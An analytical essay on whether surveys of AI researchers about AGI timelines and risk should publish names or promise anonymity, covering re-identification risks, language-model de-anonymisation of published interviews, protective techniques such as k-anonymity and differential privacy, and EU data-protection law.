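Publishing a forecaster's name makes them accountable only if the forecast can turn out to be wrong. In the World Economic Forum's 2018 collection of predictions about human-level AI, Ryota Kanai, the head of the company ARAYA, answered "2030", which will be easy to check. Pavel Kordík, of the Czech Technical University, said it might come in five years or later, which rules out almost nothing. Ben Goertzel gave the most precise forecast, 8 December 2026, but he joked that he would delay AGI until then to have a great birthday party, so a wrong date would be little evidence of poor judgement.

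### Names without answers

Some organisers reveal who took part but not what each person answered. Schuett and his co-authors asked the 51 respondents to their survey on AGI safety practices for permission to list them publicly, and 33 agreed. They collected names and affiliations in a separate form to keep them apart from the ratings. They also withheld the written answers and the demographic data, including respondents' sectors, and told respondents about these precautions beforehand.

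The list lets readers judge much of the panel's expertise and interests, but gives them no direct way to hold anyone accountable for an opinion. It does reveal a little about individual answers. There were seven statements out of 50 that no respondent disagreed with, so none of the 33 people listed can have disagreed with them.

Because people's sectors are secret, outsiders can't check one of the survey's main comparisons, whether staff of AGI labs really agreed with the statements more than academics did. Anyone who had both the ratings and the sectors could retest this using one average rating per person.

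The Delphi study of 24 AI risks published even more names. Saeri and colleagues made many of the panellists co-authors and thanked more than fifty others by name, while some chose to remain anonymous. The ratings are anonymous, and the paper reports them only in aggregate. The study hid names between rounds to stop panellists from deferring to famous colleagues or conforming to the group. Unlike protecting people from their employers, this requires only that panellists not know who wrote what while the study is running.

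Saeri and colleagues also say that anonymous collection and pooled reporting limit the influence of experts' personal interests on the results. Pooling limits how much any one person can move an average, but it doesn't remove the effect of an interest that many panellists share. Anonymity is a weaker safeguard, because an employee of an AI company can understate a risk just as easily anonymously, and with less fear of embarrassment.

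### Answers without names

Interview transcripts released without names let readers follow a person's reasoning, which a list of participants does not. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and their responses to arguments that advanced systems could be dangerous. The *AI Risk Discussions website* announcement says Gates released eleven of the transcripts. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the eleven interviewees had received an unexpected email, accepted payment for a 40-to-60-minute conversation and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Six had recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML.

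A transcript can show whether someone has considered and rejected an argument or has never heard it, whereas a survey may record 1% in both cases. But the researchers were not anonymous to Gates, who had just given them reasons to worry about AI. Someone who found those reasons silly might have been too polite to say so, and removing the name from the transcript afterwards would not correct that.

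Large surveys collect far less reasoning. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the organisers showed most of the comment boxes to only about one respondent in ten, chosen at random. They promised in 2016 to keep responses "confidential". In the consent form for the next round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers promised anonymity in anything they published and said they would release an anonymised dataset. They also said that the survey software would report each respondent's location and IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), so the promise of anonymity covered the publications but not the organisers' own files.

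Grace and her co-authors also draw the fitted curves of a random subset of respondents behind their mean curve. These curves show roughly how much people disagree, but they don't link a person's date to that person's opinion about risk. A scatter plot can link a person's answers to two questions without numbering anybody. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, each respondent is a point whose position gives the answers to two questions about risk and whose shape shows whether the person works on technical safety, strategy, both or neither.

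Müller and Bostrom's letter to respondents promised that answers would be anonymous, but anyone who wrote a comment could sign it. They published the raw data with names only where people had supplied them. Their paper quotes the opinion of only one invited expert by name, Hubert Dreyfus, who gave permission for the quotation but refused to fill in the questionnaire. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, which describes a survey in several rounds, encourages participants to publish their own answers.

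The raw data from Müller and Bostrom's survey are useful because one of the survey's pooled tables contains an error. PT-AI's public results page gives average probabilities of 26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19% for the five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. These add up to 110%. The form asked each person for probabilities totalling 100%, so the averages should also total 100%, as they do in the paper. Whoever calculated the averages may have left out blank answers separately for each outcome. A reader would need the individual answers to find the cause of the error.

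### Accountability and candour

Publishing names is most useful when a survey has few respondents and readers rely on the respondents' authority. One person with a financial interest can noticeably shift the median of 21 answers, but hardly that of 2,778. Names also let outsiders track someone's forecasts across several surveys, which matters because one survey rarely asks enough questions to show whether a person forecasts well.

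Anonymity matters most to people whose honest answer would cause them trouble. An engineer who thinks an employer's next system is dangerous, or its talk of AGI exaggerated, may not want the employer to know. A safety researcher who has come to doubt that AI is very risky may worry about getting the next grant, and a doctoral student may hesitate to contradict a supervisor. People who have signed non-disclosure agreements may be free to give a date but not the unreleased results behind it. Anonymity doesn't release them from the agreement, but it makes a suspiciously early date less likely to cause them trouble. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a survey that went to people who had recently left OpenAI as well as current staff. Former employees no longer depend on the company for promotion, although old agreements may still bind them.

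These pressures push answers in different directions. An employer that is raising money may welcome early dates, while a university department may find them embarrassing. So we can't correct named surveys by assuming that everyone's private date is earlier, or later, than the published one.

Comparing existing surveys doesn't show how naming people affects their answers, because the surveys asked about different things. The median date for a 50% chance was 2035 in Kruel's named interviews, which asked about science, mathematics, engineering and programming. It was 2040 among the numbered participants at AGI-09, for the Turing test, and 2050 at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference, for virtually all cognitive work. Müller and Bostrom describe the 2011 survey as anonymous and call the group "a bit more guarded" despite its overlap with AGI-09. The dates were later where people were less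 identifiable, but the broader standard in 2011 could easily account for that survey's later date.

The answers on risk are also hard to interpret. Most of Kruel's named interviewees seem to have found human extinction from AI implausible, whereas Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who were promised anonymity, gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%. The difference could arise because researchers are reluctant to admit worry in public, or because different people were asked different questions. A mean of 18% is also compatible with most respondents thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

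A randomised trial could separate these explanations. The organisers would recruit people willing to have their answers published under their names, then tell a random half that this would happen and promise the other half anonymity. They would need to ask for consent before assigning the groups, because otherwise people who objected to being named would drop out of only one group. Suppose that 38% of the anonymous group gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and that naming people lowered this to 28%. The trial would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is feasible for a survey the size of ESPAI, but not for a conference poll. The trial would still miss people who refuse to be named under any circumstances, whose public and private answers may differ most.

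Surveys can keep much of the accountability that names provide without publishing them. The Forecasting Research Institute can score each LEAP panellist's forecasts as long as it knows who made them. The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers also relied on records linking people to their 2016 answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the combined forecast of the 49 people whose answers could be matched moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date for the whole survey hardly changed, from 2061 to 2060. Forty-nine people are too few to give the 14-year shift much weight, but nobody could have detected it without the records.

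For most surveys, it is probably best to publish each person's answers together under a number, keep the names on file, and let respondents sign their answers if they wish. An independent reviewer could inspect the file if someone doubted the respondents' qualifications or the organisers' honesty. Respondents would have to trust whoever held the file, and even a completely discreet person might have to disclose names. In the 2022 AI Impacts consent form, the organisers warned that they could share people's data with public authorities if lawfully ordered to do so.

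## When an anonymous respondent can be recognised

Organisers who remove a respondent's name usually keep other details, such as the type of employer, and readers can sometimes work out the name from those. This is easier in AI research than in most fields because conferences publish lists of authors and sometimes of attendees, universities and companies have staff pages, and many researchers state their views on AGI in public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the organisers of the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used public sources to look up respondents' workplace types, citation counts and countries of undergraduate degree. Anyone else could probably find these details for nearly everyone on the conference author lists.

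Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, showed that date of birth, sex and postal district can be enough to identify someone in data without names. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had shared their medical records without names, believing the data to be anonymous. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter register of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six people on it had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those, Weld, lived in his postal district. The medical data included the same three details, so Sweeney could identify his records.

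A quasi-identifier is a set of details, like these three, that outsiders can find elsewhere and that together can identify a person. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these details that appears in it appears at least k times. A reader who searches a 5-anonymous table for a respondent by those details finds at least five matching records.

k-anonymity hides which record belongs to a person, but not always what the record contains. In one of Sweeney's example tables, where k = 2, the only two black women born in 1965 both have hypertension. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Similarly, if all five senior industry researchers in a survey gave a 50% chance of catastrophe, anyone who knows that one of them took part can learn that person's answer.

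### Alone in the survey or alone in the field

k-anonymity counts matches within the published data, but someone who is alone in a survey may have many counterparts in the field. Suppose that a survey has one respondent who is a senior academic in Asia, and that 200 such people exist. A reader with no idea which of them took part would guess right once in 200 times. This respondent is unique in the sample but not in the population. Sweeney would have preferred to count matches in the population, but a data holder cannot know what information everyone else has, so k-anonymity uses the count that the holder can make.

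A colleague who knows that someone took part can recognise that person's response if their details are unique in the sample, even if people outside the sample share them. Colleagues can learn who took part because people mention surveys to one another and some organisers publish participants' names, as Schuett and his co-authors did for 33 of their 51 respondents. In a survey of researchers in natural language processing, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), the organisers offered to thank the 138 respondents by name or alias in a future paper.

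A low response rate gives respondents some protection from readers who don't know who took part. At 15%, about one invited author in seven answers. If seven invited authors share the same details and one of them answered, a guess has a one-in-seven chance of being right. At 65%, the rate for the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the only respondent with a given set of details probably shares them with at most one or two other people invited. Persuading more people to answer therefore reduces the room for non-response bias but weakens anonymity.

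### Twenty-seven combinations

Suppose a survey publishes each respondent's employer type, career stage and region, with three categories for each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If respondents are equally likely to fall into any of them, each other person has a 26/27 chance of being in a different combination from a given respondent. In a survey of 21 people, the size of the AGI-09 poll, the chance that nobody shares a respondent's combination is

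(26/27)²⁰ = 47%,

so about ten of the 21 would be alone. With 2,778 respondents, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the average combination holds about 103 people, and practically nobody is alone.

Real groups are uneven, so a large sample protects typical respondents much better than unusual ones. Suppose that for each of the three details, 70% of people are in the most common category, 20% in the next and 10% in the rarest, with no connection between the details. In the small survey, the expected number of people who are alone falls from ten to about five, because most respondents share a few common combinations. But someone with the rarest combination, which only 0.1% of people have, has a 98% chance of being alone. In the large survey, about three people have that combination, compared with 103 if the groups were even.

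Adding details can also undo the protection that size gives. The last row of the table replaces the three regions with 45 countries and the three career stages with ten bands of experience, and adds two gender categories.

| Published details | Combinations | Expected number alone among 21 | Expected number alone among 2,778 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three details with two equal categories each | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
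| Three details with three equal categories each | 27 | 10 | 0 |
| Three details with categories of 70%, 20% and 10% | 27 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Employer type, experience, country and gender, evenly spread | 2,700 | 21 | 990 |

### What averages can reveal

Publishing only averages doesn't always solve the problem. If M₁ is the mean answer of a group of n people, and M₂ is the mean of the same group without one member, that member's answer is

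x = nM₁ − (n − 1)M₂.

Suppose six industry respondents give an average 20% chance of catastrophe, and another table gives an average of 12% for the five who work in North America. The sixth must have answered 6 × 20 − 5 × 12 = 60%. Anybody who knows which respondent works elsewhere now knows that person's answer, even though neither table shows a group of one. Organisers can accidentally reveal an answer in the same way if they publish a result, remove one respondent and publish a correction.

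Rounding gives little protection to small groups. If the organisers round both averages to whole percentages, the sixth person's answer must still be between 54.5% and 65.5%. In a survey of 2,778 people, the same rounding could make the calculated answer wrong by more than 2,700 percentage points, so subtraction would reveal nothing.

Anyone who knows that a particular person belonged to a small group of respondents can sometimes infer roughly what that person answered from the group's average alone. In Severin Field's survey, the safety researchers, who almost certainly numbered seven, gave an average rating of 1.29 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Seven whole-number ratings with that average must add up to nine, so at least five people gave a 1 and nobody gave more than a 3.

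The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU privacy law, suggests a check for this kind of leak in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Organisers can produce the results once with a person's record and once without it. If a reader could infer something about that person only from the version with the record, the published data relate to that person.

### Linked answers and written comments

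If organisers publish each person's answers together, as the AGI-09 organisers did, a reader who recognises one answer also learns who gave the rest. For example, Ben Goertzel has published a date for human-level AI, 8 December 2026. If that date appeared in a numbered record, many readers would guess that the record was his and would then know his supposedly anonymous answers about risk.

Less striking answers can also identify a person if there are enough of them. Six questions with ten possible answers each allow a million patterns, so many of 2,778 respondents could have a pattern that nobody else has. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a handful of each person's film preferences, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Someone could match a researcher's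 survey answers to their blog posts about AGI in the same way.

The EDPB gives opinion surveys as an example of data that outsiders probably cannot link to other records, provided the surveys contain no demographic details that could be traced to a person. It also assumes that nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for most people and most opinions, but not for researchers who say in interviews when they expect AGI.

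Written comments add further clues, because people tend to explain their opinions by describing their own work.

### Language models and the Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its chatbot, Claude, had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work. The company had removed some details from the transcripts. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether widely available language models could identify the 125 scientists among the interviewees. Twenty-four of them mentioned a publication, and Li found the specific work for six of those 24, at a cost of less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of these works were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author. A paper with several authors narrows the search to a few people.

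The success rate depends on the denominator. Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) gives a rate of 25%, or six of 24 interviews. Those six are about 5% of all 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the same interviews and named 11 people, judging nine of the identifications correct and two wrong. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks.

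The researchers had no list of the interviewees' real names, so all of these figures rest on their own judgement of whether a transcript fitted a person. To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. That figure probably overstates the risk for most survey respondents, because everyone in the test had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. It may be a better guide for AI researchers, many of whom have a personal website and a list of publications. Three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web.

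Being recognised could harm the interviewees. Li notes that some criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Recognition may also become more likely over time, because a project that was unpublished at the time of the interview is easier to find once it is published.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no other action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later told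 Northeastern University that the company had not attributed any response to an individual and that it follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

The reply addresses the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but not the charge that participants misunderstood the risk. In the general workforce interviews, Claude had told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic may have literally kept that promise, since other people attributed the interviews, but a participant could easily have understood it as a promise of anonymity. The company has not disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it explained the difference between non-attribution and anonymity.

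### Protections and their costs

The simplest protection is to use broader categories. With two categories for each detail instead of three, the number of people with a unique combination of details in the evenly spread survey of 21 falls from ten to one or two. But "industry" then covers both an engineer training the largest models and a data scientist at a bank, so readers can't compare the opinions of these two groups, as they may want to.

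A minimum group size lets a survey report keep detailed categories but leaves out small groups. *From Insights to Actions* reported no group with fewer than ten people and withheld the full responses. A minimum of ten would have hidden the opinions of Field's seven safety researchers, probably the most interesting group in his survey. The rule also fails if readers can work out a hidden group's answers by subtracting the other groups from the total, so organisers may have to leave out a second group.

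Survey organisers can also separate the parts of each record. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* shared its data on AI researchers only after removing demographic and professional details and all written answers. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce its analysis of how researchers' opinions vary with their backgrounds. Organisers can go further and shuffle the answers to each question separately. Readers can still calculate every median, but they can't tell whether the people who expect AGI early are also the most worried.

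Paraphrasing is meant for written comments and interviews. Wen and Li tested it on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one model had identified. The models' average success rate at identifying the person was 75.1% on the original text, 62.0% after software masked the names of people, places and organisations, and 45.9% when the text was also paraphrased. After masking alone, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one model. Paraphrasing helps, but it doesn't make a detailed interview anonymous. It can also change the meaning, for example by turning a forecast that AGI will "plausibly" arrive by 2040 into one that it will "probably" arrive by then.

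Replacing true details with false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34.2%, but readers would then judge a respondent's expertise from invented facts.

Restricted access avoids these distortions by letting approved researchers see the full records under an agreement. But fewer people can then check the results, and someone has to decide whom to approve. The EDPB also warns against relying on contracts alone, because the parties may change or ignore them.

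### How much noise is enough

Organisers can also add random noise to each published average. Differential privacy measures the protection this gives. Changing one person's answer can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, where the organisers choose ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

For a mean of n answers between 0 and 100, one person can change the result by at most 100/n points. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale

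b = 100 / (nε).

The scale is also the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign. The table shows what this means at ε = 1.

| People in the average | Average size of the noise | The noise stays within this range 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (LEAP's members at five leading AI companies) | 5.0 points | ±15.0 points |
| 21 (AGI-09) | 4.8 points | ±14.3 points |
| 76 (LEAP's whole industry group) | 1.3 points | ±3.9 points |
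| 2,778 (AI Impacts, 2023) | 0.04 points | ±0.11 points |

For the largest survey the noise is negligible next to ordinary sampling error. For 21 people it could turn a 10% average into 20%.

These figures are for a single average, and each further result reveals a little more about everyone in the survey. To publish ten averages with a total ε of 1, organisers can give each average ε = 0.1. The noise in each is then ten times as large, at 0.36 points for 2,778 people and 48 points for 21. AGI dates have no upper limit, so organisers would have to cap the answers before adding noise or publish probabilities for fixed years instead.

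Adding noise is less suitable for individual records. Sweeney notes in *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression* that noise can preserve the overall statistics but make the information about each person untrue. Readers could then no longer check a numbered respondent's forecast against what happened.

### The few respondents from frontier companies

Many readers would most like to see separate results for researchers at frontier companies, but surveys reach few of them, partly because author lists miss those who don't publish. LEAP has 20 panellists at five leading companies. With a minimum group size of ten, the Forecasting Research Institute could publish one figure for all 20, but not a separate figure for each company. Splitting the 20 into three career stages would also leave at least one group below the minimum.

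A job title can also identify an anonymous respondent. In the consent form for *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), the organisers explain that anonymous answers will appear with the person's role but not their name, for example "a PhD student at a university". That description fits many thousands of people, but "the chief scientist of a leading AI company" would fit only a few.

An employer is also more likely than a stranger to recognise who gave an answer. It knows who works on what, has probably read its staff's internal arguments about AGI, and may be able to see a survey invitation sent to a work address. The EDPB lists colleagues among the people whose knowledge organisers may need to consider. Managers may therefore be able to identify a respondent even in a group that looks large enough to prevent the public from doing so.

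Recruiting more frontier researchers would improve both precision and privacy. With 100 of them, the average noise at ε = 1 would fall to one point. Until a survey recruits that many, its organisers should probably publish a few group-wide results chosen in advance and keep the individual records private. Readers would not learn whether staff at one company are more worried than staff at another, but a survey with four people from each company could hardly show that.

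### What the law and consent forms require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, meaning data that don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. It is hard to argue that an attempt costing 50 cents takes too much effort. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also considers realistic risks rather than purely hypothetical ones. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* describes as a check of whether a determined person with access to resources could identify individuals.

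Replacing names with numbers does not make the data anonymous for organisers who keep the list of names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered comments that an EU agency had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency had sent some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. It accepted that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people who commented, but the agency could, so it had to tell them that it would pass on their comments. The court was applying the EU institutions' own data protection rules, but the European Data Protection Board uses the same reasoning for the GDPR. By that reasoning, AGI forecasts are personal data for survey organisers who can still link them to names, even if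 the outside researchers who receive the numbered answers can't.

The EDPB also says that a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If one of 2,778 respondents remains identifiable, the organisers must treat the entire file as personal data unless they handle that person's record separately. They should avoid calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if anyone in it is still identifiable. The guidelines are a draft, open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

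The European Commission has also proposed stating in the GDPR that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May, circulated among the member states' governments, removed this change. Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, opposes the change.

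The wording of consent forms varies a good deal. The organisers of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of the general public, promised to remove combinations of demographic details that might re-identify someone. The organisers of a major machine learning conference sent its authors and reviewers an anonymous link to the survey for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), whereas AI Impacts uses private links. Since March 2026, Anthropic has told interviewees that it may publish their "de-identified responses", consistent with choices they make during the session.

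The most useful consent form for a survey about AGI would probably avoid the word "anonymous" unless nobody, including the organisers, could reasonably trace an answer to the person who gave it. It would explain who keeps the names, which details will appear beside each answer, whether readers will see a respondent's answers together, and whether a colleague might recognise the respondent. These disclosures could lower the response rate, and the people with the most to lose, including staff at frontier companies, might be the first to decline.
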